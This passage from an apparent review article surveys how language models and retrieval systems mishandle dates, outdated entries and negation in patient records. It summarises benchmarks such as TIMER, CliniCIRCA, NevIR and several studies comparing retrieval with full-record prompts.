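Old text causes the reverse error, in which a model reports something as current after it has ended, as it might with the copied metformin entry in line 6. A knowledge graph can preserve the same kind of mistake. In one of Stinard's examples, the graph still labeled a patient's gallstones as present, and the model wrongly relied on that label when answering a question about past conditions. The model answered correctly once the software selected facts marked as past and supplied evidence from both admissions.

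A model may also answer wrongly even when its input includes the newer evidence. When Stinard gave Claude Opus 4.6 all of a patient's notes, the model answered only 18% of the questions about current state correctly, according to a keyword-based score.

Discharge summaries deserve particular care because they cover a whole stay and people often read them on their own. For *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 notes with the coded tables for the same patients. The notes came from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-IV. About 42% of the items checked in discharge summaries disagreed with the tables, compared with 16% in physicians' notes and 17% in nursing notes. Discharge summaries also accounted for 727 of the 1,168 discrepancies in *EHRCon* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same group. The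 group suggests that errors may be more likely in discharge summaries because doctors write them at the end of a stay, whereas doctors and nurses write their other notes as events happen.

Some disagreements of this kind have causes other than an outdated statement. In EHRCon, 56% of the discrepancies concerned time, but in more than half of those the note and the table differed by one hour, possibly because of a software fault. A one-hour difference matters little when the question is whether a patient still has a disease. Either the note or the table can also be wrong.

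Kwon and colleagues then built EHR-INSPECTOR, which uses a language model to compare a patient's notes with the tables in the record. The tables mostly cover the current hospital stay, while the notes also mention old illnesses and future plans. The model therefore first classifies each item in the notes as past, active or planned, and checks only the active ones. Otherwise, the system would look for an operation from ten years ago in this week's tables and report it as missing.

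In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the step lowered precision, the share of the system's selected items that it judged correctly, from 72% to 63%. Recall, the share of the annotators' items that it judged correctly, rose from 77% to 80% because the system checked more items. Access to dates in the tables also helped. Without the tools that retrieve table entries by time and condition, the combined score (F1) fell from 74.8 to 71.3. Removing the tools that match a term in the note to an item in the tables raised F1 slightly.

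Kwon and colleagues sampled 100 errors from each of four models and sorted them into five types. The most common type for every model was premature conclusion, in which the model stopped searching before it had enough evidence. Temporal reasoning errors, a separate type, arose mainly from notes that describe interwoven events out of order, which makes it hard to tell when something happened.

GPT-OSS 20B made relatively few temporal errors, mainly because it often stopped before reaching the stage where they occur. A low count of temporal errors can therefore mean that a model completed less of the task. The samples contain only errors, so they can't show how often a model makes temporal errors overall.

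### Questions that span several years

Many questions about change need evidence from visits years apart. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) presents a test and a training method for such questions, having found that existing tests hardly covered them. Records in one existing set, MIMIC-Instr, cover an average of 7.2 days. Records in another, MedAlign, average almost 11 years, and clinicians wrote its instructions. But 55% of those instructions concern the last quarter of the record, and 30% concern the last twentieth, so a model could do fairly well on MedAlign while ignoring most of a patient's history.

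The team wanted to control which part of a record each question was about. They gave a language model a patient's visits in order and asked it to write questions and answers, each with the dates of the visits that supported it. They then calculated where each date fell in the record:

position = (date of the evidence − first date) / (last date − first date)

An event's position runs from 0 at the first visit to 1 at the last. The invented chart runs for 212 days, and the patient stopped metformin on day 190, so that event's position is 0.90. When the team let the model choose freely, its questions clustered at the beginning and end of the records.

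The resulting test, TIMER-Bench, keeps only questions that need evidence from more than one date. Its records cover about three and a half years on average. Three clinicians reviewed 100 of the questions and answers and gave them average scores of 98 out of 100 for accuracy, 95 for clinical relevance and 80 for how much reasoning over time they required.

The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 5,000 dated questions and answers from other patients' records, then fine-tuned two small open models on them. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge, GPT-4o mini, rated as correct and the percentage it rated as complete. It also includes a version of Llama that the team trained on ordinary medical questions.

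| Model | MedAlign, correct | MedAlign, complete | TIMER-Bench, correct | TIMER-Bench, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5 | 29.7 | 58.0 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary medical training | 45.9 | 27.7 | 59.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TIMER training | 53.5 | 37.3 | 64.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 41.9 | 67.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TIMER training | 60.4 | 43.2 | 69.2 | 53.0 |

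Training on dated examples raised Llama's two scores by an average of 7.3 percentage points on MedAlign and 9.2 on TIMER-Bench, while ordinary medical training made little difference to most of its scores. The MedAlign gain is more convincing because clinicians wrote that test. Some of the TIMER-Bench gain may come from learning the style of machine-written questions.

The evidence that training helped Qwen is much weaker. None of its scores changed by more than two points, and most of the scores have a margin of error of about five points either way. Qwen without extra training also beat the trained Llama on all four measures, so the choice of model mattered more than the training.

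Cui and colleagues also compared training sets whose questions covered the last quarter of the record, its two ends, or the whole record evenly. On a version of TIMER-Bench with evenly spread questions, Llama scored 63.7 when trained on the last quarter, 61.7 when trained on the two ends, and 64.5 when trained on the even spread. On MedAlign, which favors recent events, the model trained on the last quarter did best, with 55.5. These results suggest that training questions should resemble the ones a system will receive, but the differences are small compared with the margins. The table's scores for TIMER-trained Llama are for the version trained on the two ends.

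The paper's worked examples show what these errors look like. All three come from Llama 3.1 8B before the training.

* **Using visits from outside the period:** The question asked how the patient's weight had changed over the past year and whether a medication or its dose needed adjusting. The model described a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg during the second half of 2021. By January 2023 the patient weighed 64 kg, so the recent trend was downward.
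* **Reporting a trend that did not happen:** The model answered that a patient's hearing loss had improved somewhat, but the record showed no improvement.
* **Attaching a value to the wrong date:** Asked for a child's height at age 9, the model gave 135.3 cm, which a clinician had measured when the child was 8. The right figure was 139 cm, from four months later.

In the weight example, the model's answer could get the direction of change wrong even if every figure it quoted was accurate. Both weights are in the record, so looking them up would not reveal the error. The team chose these examples to illustrate the benefit of training and did not count how often each failure occurred.

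Other small open models have similar trouble. *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on tasks such as summarizing intensive care stays of several days. The models struggled to follow how a patient's condition progressed, and a longer context did not consistently improve their reasoning.

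### Dates that are more exact than the record

Software that builds a timeline needs a date for each fact, but many facts in patient records are undated. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle these facts in 52 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. All the patients had a psychiatric diagnosis, although many were in hospital for another reason.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first split each summary into short statements, such as one drug or one test result. It then gave each statement one of four tags:

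| Tag | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Exact | The statement itself contains a date |
| Approximate | The timing follows from another date, such as the day of admission |
| Pre-admission | The fact was already true before the stay, and has no date |
| Indeterminate | None of the other tags fits |

The instructions told the model never to guess, because a wrong date is worse than a coarse one.

Human annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked all 15,891 tagged statements and found 629 errors. Of these, 608 concerned time and only 21 were of other kinds. Temporal errors occurred in 3.8% of the statements, but they averaged about 12 per summary, and 50 of the 52 summaries had at least one.

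In 175 of the temporal errors (29%), the model assigned a date to something that was already true before the patient arrived. Of these, 151 concerned drugs patients already took at home, and 24 concerned personal details such as age or sex. An automated judge missed nearly all of these errors.

In the invented chart, the equivalent mistake would be to tag "on metformin" in the discharge summary with 10 September, the day the patient came to the hospital. A reader could then conclude that the hospital had started the drug, when she had been taking it for at least six months and stopped that day. If every home medicine is tagged with the admission date, the timeline can't show which drugs are new.

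Some of these errors depend on the labeling rules. A patient who takes a drug at home usually also takes it on the day of admission, so the admission date is usually accurate, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a start date. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme built around dates can force artificial timing on lasting facts, such as a patient's sex or long-term substance use. They suggest comparing it with schemes that have a label for timeless facts or that record the interval during which each fact held.

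The task also left out several difficulties, which helped keep the overall error rate low. The model worked from one document at a time, so it never had to reconcile a discharge summary with a later clinic note. It was given the dates of birth, admission and discharge. It also did not have to decide whether old conditions had ended, because the pre-admission tag covers both finished and continuing ones. The instructions give "The patient has a history of depression" as an example of that tag. Gemini could therefore tag line 3 of the invented chart correctly without deciding whether the woman still has heart failure.

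The comparison of 11 models suggests that understanding a statement and dating it are separate abilities. The automated judge scored each model from 1 to 5. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, scored 4.98 both for finding the statements and for preserving their meaning, but 2.67 for their timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.83 for timing and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.77. All the timing scores may be too high, because the judge tended to overlook invented dates on home medicines.

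Zhang and colleagues also trained five open models on timelines that Gemini had produced for 750 other hospital stays. Four of the five got better at tagging time, measured against the human-checked tags. Mistral 24B, for example, rose from 0.57 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the five before training, fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Training on examples with dates helped weaker models more than the strongest one in both TIMER and CliniCIRCA.

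### Putting events in order

A text can make the order of events clear without dates, as in "the rash came after the fever". *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recover such an order, and whether repeated checking helps. It used 3,166 reports of symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination from a US surveillance system. Patients, health workers and manufacturers submit these reports, which typically contain about 100 words. They are much simpler than patient records, with no copied notes and no conflicting documents.

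The model received a report and a list of the symptoms in it. It had to sort the symptoms from earliest to latest, grouping those that were simultaneous. In the full method, a verifier scored the draft out of five and explained what was wrong, and the model wrote a new version. This continued until a draft scored at least three or the model had made four attempts. The table shows the percentage of reports for which the final grouping and order matched the reference exactly.

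| Model | One attempt, no verifier | Up to four attempts, with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 14.4 | 20.9 |

The measure counts a whole report as wrong if even one symptom is misplaced. All the models tended to use too few groups, treating successive symptoms as simultaneous.

Checking helped three of the four models, but not always by improving how they handled time. For Llama and MedGemma, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and He and colleagues attribute it to corrected formatting. Revision raised GPT-4.1's score from 26.9 after one attempt to 34.9 after two, and then the score leveled off. Claude's score fell slightly because the verifier kept rejecting drafts that were nearly right and the revisions introduced new errors.

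The wording of the first prompt mattered about as much as the checking. With a different opening prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 34.9 on its first attempt, almost as high as the full method scored after four. Claude scored 40.4, the highest result in the study. Further revision with that prompt made both models' results worse. Repeated checking therefore does not guarantee a better timeline, and developers should compare it with a good single prompt before adopting it.

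Models can also disregard a clearly stated order of events when it conflicts with a familiar medical pattern. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports an informal test by the physician Peter Farag. The prompt described a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who began coughing two months ago. She then saw her doctor for a checkup, forgot to mention the cough, and left with a prescription for enalapril, a blood pressure drug. The model had to find what triggered the cough and ask questions until it was confident.

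Enalapril is known to cause a dry cough, but it can't have caused one that began before the patient took it. In September 2025, Farag gave eight models a prompt describing such a case. All eight attributed the cough to enalapril without asking a question first. Some did not correct themselves even when he told them to write out a timeline.

Farag repeated the test in March 2026 with 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time. A test version of Grok 4.20, which has several copies of the model debate the answer, was right in some of its 40 runs, almost always when the debate lasted more than 33 seconds. According to Farag, these were the runs in which one copy checked the timeline. The other 11 models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the enalapril as the cause every time.

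The test is only an illustration, because it uses one short invented case, not a patient record. Farag's expected answer, a form of acid reflux without heartburn, is also debatable, because the prompt contains little evidence for it beyond the weight gain. The error about enalapril is clearer, because the order of events alone rules the drug out.

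## How searching the record loses negation and dates

A RAG system gives the model only the top-ranked chunks of the record, often about ten. The standard search formulas score how well a chunk matches the subject of a question. The scores don't account for whether a condition is recorded as present or absent, or for when the chunk was written.

### Keyword search and the word "no"

BM25, the usual formula for sparse retrieval, adds up points for each word in the question that also occurs in the chunk:

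score = sum over the question's words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and A is the average chunk length. N is the number of chunks in the record, and n is the number that contain the word. The settings k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for rare words and small for common ones.

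Suppose a record has 1,000 chunks averaging 100 words, with "pneumonia" in 20 of them and "no" in 600. The IDF is then 3.89 for "pneumonia" and 0.51 for "no". Chunk A has 100 words and contains "pneumonia" once but not "no". Chunk B is chunk A with "no evidence of" inserted before "pneumonia", and chunk C is chunk A with "no known allergies" inserted after that word.

| Words searched for | A: "pneumonia" | B: "no evidence of pneumonia" | C: "pneumonia, no known allergies" |
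|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| no, pneumonia | 3.89 | 4.35 | 4.35 |

The top row is the usual case, because a clinician who asks "Does she have pneumonia?" doesn't type "no". Chunk B scores 0.05 less than chunk A only because it is three words longer. If the question contains "no", chunk B gains about 0.5, roughly an eighth of what "pneumonia" contributes. Chunk C gains the same amount, although its "no" is about allergies, because BM25 ignores word order. Some search software discards "no" as too common to be useful.

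### Why opposite statements have similar embeddings

Dense retrieval usually compares the embedding of the question, q, with the embedding of each chunk, c, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The top line multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

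An embedding model gives "pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia" vectors that point in nearly the same direction because the phrases concern the same disease and organ and appear in the same kind of document. Training does little to separate them. The model learns from questions paired with passages that answer them and passages that don't. Most of the wrong passages are about something else, so the model can usually pick the right one by topic alone.

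The embedding retains some trace of the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match text with images, measured how far a text's vector moves when "not" is added. The vector shifted by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the two vectors are equally long, that shift lowers their cosine similarity only from 1 to about 0.95. A different topic can easily change the score by more than that, and a single "no" probably matters even less in a chunk of several hundred words.

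### When a negated sentence is the right result

It is often useful for opposite statements to get similar scores. If the question is whether the woman in the invented chart has pneumonia, the best evidence is line 5, "No evidence of pneumonia". A search that retrieves both line 4 and line 5 has worked correctly, and the model can then infer that the scan settled the question.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes how older systems for searching medical records used NegEx and ConText to filter out negated mentions, which made the results more precise. That makes sense for a researcher who wants a list of patients with pneumonia, but for a question about one patient, the same filter would remove the CT report and leave the emergency doctor's suspicion. It could also remove a lot of text, since 11.7% of the medical concepts were negated in *Evaluation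 of Doc'EDS*, which describes a search tool for French patient records.

### How part of the evidence goes missing

The search does harm when it retrieves only one side of a conflict. In a long record, a suspected pneumonia may appear in the triage note, the doctor's note, the scan order and several nursing notes, while the finding that rules it out appears once, in the CT report. All these chunks get similar scores, so small differences in length or wording decide which rank in the top ten.

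Searches of real notes often miss the relevant chunk. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (Ali, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions about 200 patients who had had weight-loss surgery. Each question had one designated source chunk. A combination of BM25 and dense retrieval placed that chunk in the top ten for 46.6% of the questions. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk, then reordered up to 60 candidates and raised the figure to 60.6%. For another 22.2% of the questions, the source chunk was not among the candidates, so the reranker could not recover it.

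With the reranker, the answering model (Qwen3-8B) answered 63.4% of the questions correctly when it had the designated chunk and 25.9% when it did not. These figures are approximate because the same model judged the answers. When the designated chunk was missing, another note may still have contained the same fact. Ali and colleagues did not report separate results for negated or outdated facts, so their results don't show how often the missing chunk contained a denial or a correction.

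Sometimes the search finds the right passage, but a chunk boundary has cut off the words needed to interpret it. If a note reads "Denies fever, chills, cough, night sweats, weight loss and chest pain" and a chunk ends after "cough", the next chunk begins with "night sweats, weight loss and chest pain", which looks like a list of complaints. A boundary below the heading "Family History" can make the mother's breast cancer look like the patient's. The date is usually at the top of a note, so every chunk after the first may lack it.

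Many systems let neighboring chunks overlap to reduce this problem. *CliniQ* (2025), a test of search over hospital discharge summaries, used 100-word chunks that overlapped by 10 words. That overlap would preserve the word "denies" in the example above, but not a heading 40 words earlier. Ali and colleagues split long notes at line breaks, but 7.75% of their chunks were still too long for the embedding model. Dividing the text into overlapping windows that fit the model did not change the results.

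The evidence on whether better chunk boundaries help is mixed. CliniQ used simple fixed-length chunks because earlier work had found no consistent gain from more elaborate methods. But *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), which searched medical textbooks, found that fixed-length chunks that ignored the books' structure did about as well as no retrieval. *CLI-RAG* (2025) describes a system that keeps each chunk within one section of a note. None of these papers counted how often a boundary separated a condition from its negation, heading or date. Such errors could be common enough to matter without much affecting average scores.

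Copied text can also fill the list. If eight notes repeat "Type 2 diabetes, on metformin", those copies can take eight of the ten places, and the note that records the end of the treatment can then appear only in one of the other two. The repetition may also make the old statement look well supported. Ali and colleagues had already deleted exact duplicate notes, but still found 7,925 duplicate chunks, a tenth of the total. They removed chunks that were identical except for capital letters and spacing, so a copy with one changed word would have stayed in.

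A newer statement can also rank below older ones because it doesn't use the words in the query. If a doctor records the end of metformin treatment as "oral diabetes drug held, kidneys worse", a BM25 search for "metformin" gives that chunk a score of zero, while every old medication list scores well. Dense retrieval has a better chance of finding the new line, but it may still rank the old lists higher because they match the question more closely.

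Search can also make the newest evidence easier to find. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a bone marrow disease whose latest biopsy was normal. With dense retrieval, Claude Opus 4.7 found the biopsy report. When the model was given the patient's most recent notes instead, it contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed, because duplicated text and unclear dates obscured the report.

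### Tests of negation in search

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is the best-known test of whether search systems account for negation. It consists of 2,556 pairs of nearly identical passages. One pair describes steel replacing nickel in coins, everywhere "except in the United States and Canada" in one passage and throughout the Americas in the other. Each passage has a question that only it answers, and a system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions.

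Random ordering would score 25%. A system that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same passage for both questions, which scores zero, so results below 25% are common. Weller and colleagues found that the embeddings of the two passages were nearly identical. Three people who tried ten of the pairs got all of them right.

Van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer systems. Their results depended heavily on how a system compares a question with a passage.

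| Type of system | How it compares question and passage | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts shared words, weighted by rarity | 2.0% |
| Learned sparse retrieval | Uses word weights that a neural network has learned | 7.9–9.9% |
| Dense retrieval | Compares one vector for each text | 6.5–39.0% |
| Late interaction | Compares separate vectors for each word or part of a word | 12.8–19.8% |
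| Cross-encoder | Reads the question and one passage together | 24.9–65.2% |
| Language model as ranker | Reads the question and all the candidates, then orders them | 11.4–77.3% |

Only one dense system, GritLM-7B, did better than chance. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model since succeeded by newer ones, scored highest. TF-IDF scored low partly because, under the test's rules, question writers could not use words that appeared in only one of the two passages.

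Systems that read the question and passage together are too slow to search a large collection, so they usually reorder a short list produced by a faster method. They can move the CT report up that list, but can't add it if the faster method left it out.

Extra training on NevIR's examples raised the scores to about 50% for dense retrieval and 75% for a cross-encoder, but made both worse at ordinary search. Stopping the training earlier reduced this decline. Only the cross-encoder also improved on a second negation test, which suggests that the other systems had mostly learned the style of the examples.

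NevIR scores are not error rates for searches of patient records, because the test uses general text and defines success differently from chart search. Weller and colleagues excluded yes-or-no questions because both passages in a pair would be relevant to them. "Does she have pneumonia?" is such a question. A low NevIR score means that a system can't identify which of two opposite statements fits a question, but a clinical search often needs to return both. Weller and colleagues similarly note that a fast first search may work well enough because it retrieves similar passages regardless of negation.

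NevIR also covers some forms of negation much better than others. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts negation by how a text expresses it. The clinical examples in this table are invented.

| Type | How it works | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | A word such as "no" or "not" | "No fever" |
| Exclusionary | An exception, or a word such as "all" or "some" | "Normal except for the left lung" |
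| Affixal | A prefix or suffix | "Nontender abdomen" |
| Implicit | A word with a negative meaning | "Denies chest pain" |
| Contrasting | A pair of opposites | "Active" and "resolved" |

The team used GPT-4o-mini to write about 3,000 test items covering all these types, then tested 20 systems on them. The keyword systems and all but one of the dense systems did poorly on every type. Most cross-encoders did well. Exceptions, expressed with words such as "besides" and "except", were significantly harder than the other types.

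The team sorted 225 NevIR pairs in the same way and classed 79 as sentential, 54 as affixal and 44 as implicit. They found no negation in another 31, and the remaining 17 belonged to other types. Systems did better on the sentential pairs than on the affixal or implicit ones. In patient records, "denies" is an implicit negation, so a test that used only "no" and "not" could overstate how well a search system would do on clinical notes. The machine-written items are a less reliable measure of absolute performance, since people got only about 66% of the pairs right.

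A newer benchmark is closer to the problem of retrieving only one side of a conflict. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, started with six collections of general text in which each topic had a list of claims that a good search should cover. A language model wrote an opposite for each claim and edited supporting documents to match. In one document, for example, it replaced a statement that a child's white blood cell count would return to normal with one that the count often remained elevated. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

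The team added the edited documents to the collections and measured what share of the original and opposite claims the top 20 results covered. Coverage fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points for BM25 and about 18 points for two dense systems, Qwen3 and Jina. Some loss was to be expected because the same number of results had to cover many more claims, but the drop suggests that adding contradictory evidence to a collection does not ensure that a search will return both sides.

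Abrishamchian and colleagues also compared the scores of each original and its edited version. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, against 58% for Qwen3 and 56% for Jina. They conclude that BM25 separates the two versions better. But BM25 cannot understand negation, so it probably favored the originals because the edits removed words that matched the question. Preferring the original would be a fault if the edited version held the newer or correct fact.

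The closest of these tests to medicine comes from *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026). The task was to find abstracts of biomedical research that supported or contradicted a claim. The table shows the scores for contradictions, which would be 1 if every search put a contradicting abstract first.

| Search method | Score for contradictions |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.109 |
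| BM25 and dense retrieval combined | 0.385 |
| BM25 with negation filter | 0.750 |
| Dense retrieval with negation filter | 0.766 |
| Dense retrieval with 25 negative rewordings of the question | 0.023 |

The filter kept only sentences that contained one of 23 negation phrases adapted from NegEx. Sahoo and colleagues blame dense retrieval for losing negation and recommend BM25. Their results suggest that the filter matters more than the choice between the two, since dense retrieval and BM25 did almost equally well with it. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the filtered systems also searched deeper into the results.

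These scores come from 64 contradicted claims and a collection of about 5,000 abstracts. In an official evaluation on some 30 million abstracts, the BM25 system with the filter scored 8.57 out of 100 for contradictions, the second-best result of any team. Patient records are much smaller, which should make the search easier, but they contain copied text and fragments that research abstracts do not. A filter that requires a negation phrase would miss corrections such as "metformin stopped".

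### Giving newer notes more weight

Search software can favor recent notes by multiplying each chunk's similarity score by a number that shrinks with age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) illustrates this with a cancer patient who has changed treatment. When a clinician asks about the patient's current status, the entries for the old and new treatments both have a similarity score of 0.8. Adjusting for age lowers the old treatment's score to 0.22, because its entry is 130 days old, and the new treatment's to 0.72, because its entry is 10 days old. A genetic test result from 160 days earlier keeps nearly all of its score, because the method sets a separate rate of reduction for each type of fact.

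Giving extra weight to recent records had a small benefit in a test on real patient records. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in the care of 976 pregnant women at a Chinese hospital. The table shows the average accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models with ordinary retrieval and with the extra weight.

| Evidence the question needs | Ordinary retrieval | With recency weighting |
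|---|---|---|
| One item | 58.8% | 60.6% |
| Several items from about the same time | 59.7% | 60.1% |
| Items spread over the record | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| All questions | 58.9% | 59.2% |

Recency weighting seems to have helped with questions about a single fact and hurt with questions that depended on older evidence, although the differences were small. The records covered a median of only 184 days, so the results may not apply to histories of ten or twenty years.

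The right discount for a fact's age also depends on the type of fact. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested different discounts on coded events from 100 hospital patients. Diagnoses did best with no discount, and laboratory results did best with the strongest. The test did not use notes. Diagnoses got a perfect score without a discount, so the test may have been too easy to show whether one would help.

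Syed and colleagues also tested recency weighting on 897 questions about news. It lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%, because many questions were about an earlier date. Favoring documents close to the date each question was about raised accuracy to 48.8% when the software was given that date, but only to 45.9% when it had to infer it from the question.

Both methods are also weak on patient records because they rely on a note's date, which is a record time rather than a valid time. For a question about the invented patient's metformin on 11 September, favoring notes from around that date would rank the outdated discharge summary above the later clinic note. Favoring the newest notes would find the clinic note, until a doctor copied "on metformin" into a newer note.

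## Retrieved passages compared with the whole record

Giving the model all of a patient's notes removes the risk that a search will miss the CT report or the note about the stopped drug. But the model must then find those lines, often among hundreds of notes full of copied text, and the longest records do not fit in any prompt.

Whether retrieval or a long prompt containing the whole record gives fewer wrong answers about a condition's status depends on the question. When a single passage contains the answer, retrieval usually does at least as well and costs much less. When the answer depends on dates or on comparing several hospital stays, any accuracy advantage from retrieval shrinks or disappears, and in some tests the long prompt does slightly better. For conditions that the notes deny or never mention, there is too little evidence to favor either design.

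This answer is based on five studies, none of which counted status errors separately. The researchers scored whole answers, which can also lose marks for reasons other than a wrong status.

### Records of a few discharge summaries

AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, compared the two designs on questions about patients in the MIMIC collections. In one of their question sets, EHR-DS-QA, each answer comes from a single note, while the answers in another, EHRNoteQA, draw on several discharge summaries.

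Their search system split the notes into 512-token chunks and ranked them twice, by BM25 and by embeddings. It then merged the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = 1 / (k + BM25 rank) + 1 / (k + dense rank)

The constant k is often 60. With that value, a chunk in third place on both lists scores 0.0317, higher than the 0.0307 for a chunk that is first on one list and tenth on the other. A reranker then chose the best 5, 10 or 15 chunks, and the software sorted them by the date of the note. If the search found both pneumonia lines in the invented chart, the model would read the suspicion before the scan, but sorting can't help if the search missed one of them.

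The table shows how correct the answers of one model, Qwen2.5 32B, were on records of at least 8,000 tokens, scored out of 100.

| Text given to the model | Answer in one note | Answer in several notes |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 50.3 | 62.5 |
| Only the notes with the answer | 51.9 | 74.2 |
| 5 chunks | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| 15 chunks | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| The full notes around the top 7 chunks | 52.8 | 72.0 |

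Qwen2.5 32B was also the judge. That could inflate its scores, but should affect every row about equally.

On questions that draw on several notes, the model scored 12 points higher when it received only the relevant ones, so the surplus notes clearly did harm. In practice, nobody knows in advance which notes are relevant. Retrieving five chunks was too few for these questions, while retrieving fifteen worked nearly as well as supplying only the relevant notes. But fifteen chunks hold up to 7,680 tokens, so in the shortest of these records the search returned almost everything.

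AlMannaa and colleagues then compared the two designs by type of question, using 185 EHRNoteQA questions about records of at least 8,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash sorted the questions into types, and a check of 20 questions found that 85% were sorted correctly. For each question, the team combined three automatic scores to decide which design had answered better or whether the two had tied.

| Type of question | Questions | Full context better | Retrieval better |
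|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time and order of events | 41 | 53.7% | 36.6% |
| Specific facts, such as drugs and test values | 93 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Discharge instructions, mental state, course of the stay | 47 | 27.7% | 61.7% |
| Absent information | 4 | 25.0% | 75.0% |

The result for questions about time is weaker than the percentages suggest. Full context did better on 22 of the 41 questions and retrieval on 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. On correctness alone, the two designs were only three points apart (63.4 and 60.4). Most of the overall difference came from the scores of a program that estimates whether one text logically implies another.

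The researchers separately read by hand 41 pairs of answers on which their automatic scores disagreed. Ten of these pairs concerned time, and full context again gave the more reliable answer in seven of them. AlMannaa and colleagues suggest that splitting the record into chunks breaks its continuity. This is plausible because a question about change requires the patient's state at two dates, and a search can return many chunks about one date and none about the other.

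Retrieval did better on three of four questions about absent information in the automatic comparison and two of three in the check by hand, but these are too few questions to mean much. When the team examined individual examples more closely, full context looked more promising for absent information, though its results were inconsistent.

### Dating a course of antibiotics

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that tests more directly whether a model can work out when something was true. When a hospital patient has a severe infection, the doctors may consult an infectious disease specialist, who reads the chart and lists the antibiotics given for that infection, with start and stop dates. Myers and colleagues used these lists from 200 hospital stays as reference answers.

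The model had to produce the same list from the notes written before the consultation, leaving out antibiotics given as a precaution or for other conditions. These stays averaged 145 notes and 108,000 tokens.

The team scored the dates of each drug with the Jaccard index:

score = days in both date ranges / days in either date range

If the specialist recorded vancomycin from 16 to 20 January and the model answered 18 to 22 January, the ranges share three days and cover seven in total, so the score is 0.43. A drug that the model missed or wrongly added scores zero.

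For retrieval, the software searched the record with the query "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" and gave the model the top 20, 40 or 60 chunks of 128 tokens. The alternative gave the model the most recent notes, up to a fixed number of tokens. Sixty chunks are roughly as long as 8,000 tokens of recent notes.

| Model | 60 chunks | Recent notes, 8,000 tokens | Recent notes, 64,000 tokens | Recent notes, 128,000 tokens |
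|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.518 | 0.428 | 0.539 | 0.507 |
| o4-mini | 0.586 | 0.553 | 0.660 | 0.611 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.611 | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.623 |

Retrieved passages scored better than the same amount of recent text for every model and came within 0.012 to 0.075 of the best long-context score. For two of the models, doubling the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens made the answers worse. The retrieval scores were also all better than the 0.465 the team got by copying dates from the hospital's table of administered drugs, because the table does not show which infection a drug was for.

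Retrieval was slightly better than long context at identifying which drugs the patient had received, but slightly worse at establishing the dates. When only the drug names were scored, retrieving 60 chunks gave F1 scores of 77.7, 80.1 and 77.9 for the three models, while the best long-context scores were 76.2, 77.5 and 73.4.

The wording of the search may explain some of this. The query was about what the patient "is taking" and mentioned neither starting nor stopping, so a passage was no more likely to reach the top 60 because it recorded the end of a treatment. A second search for stopped drugs might narrow the gap, but the team used only one query per task.

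Neither design could have produced a perfect list. For 22.4% of the reference drugs the team examined, the notes lacked the information needed to give the drug and its exact dates, most often because the patient had come from another hospital. The search also missed relevant information for 32% of the drugs when it was limited to 20 chunks.

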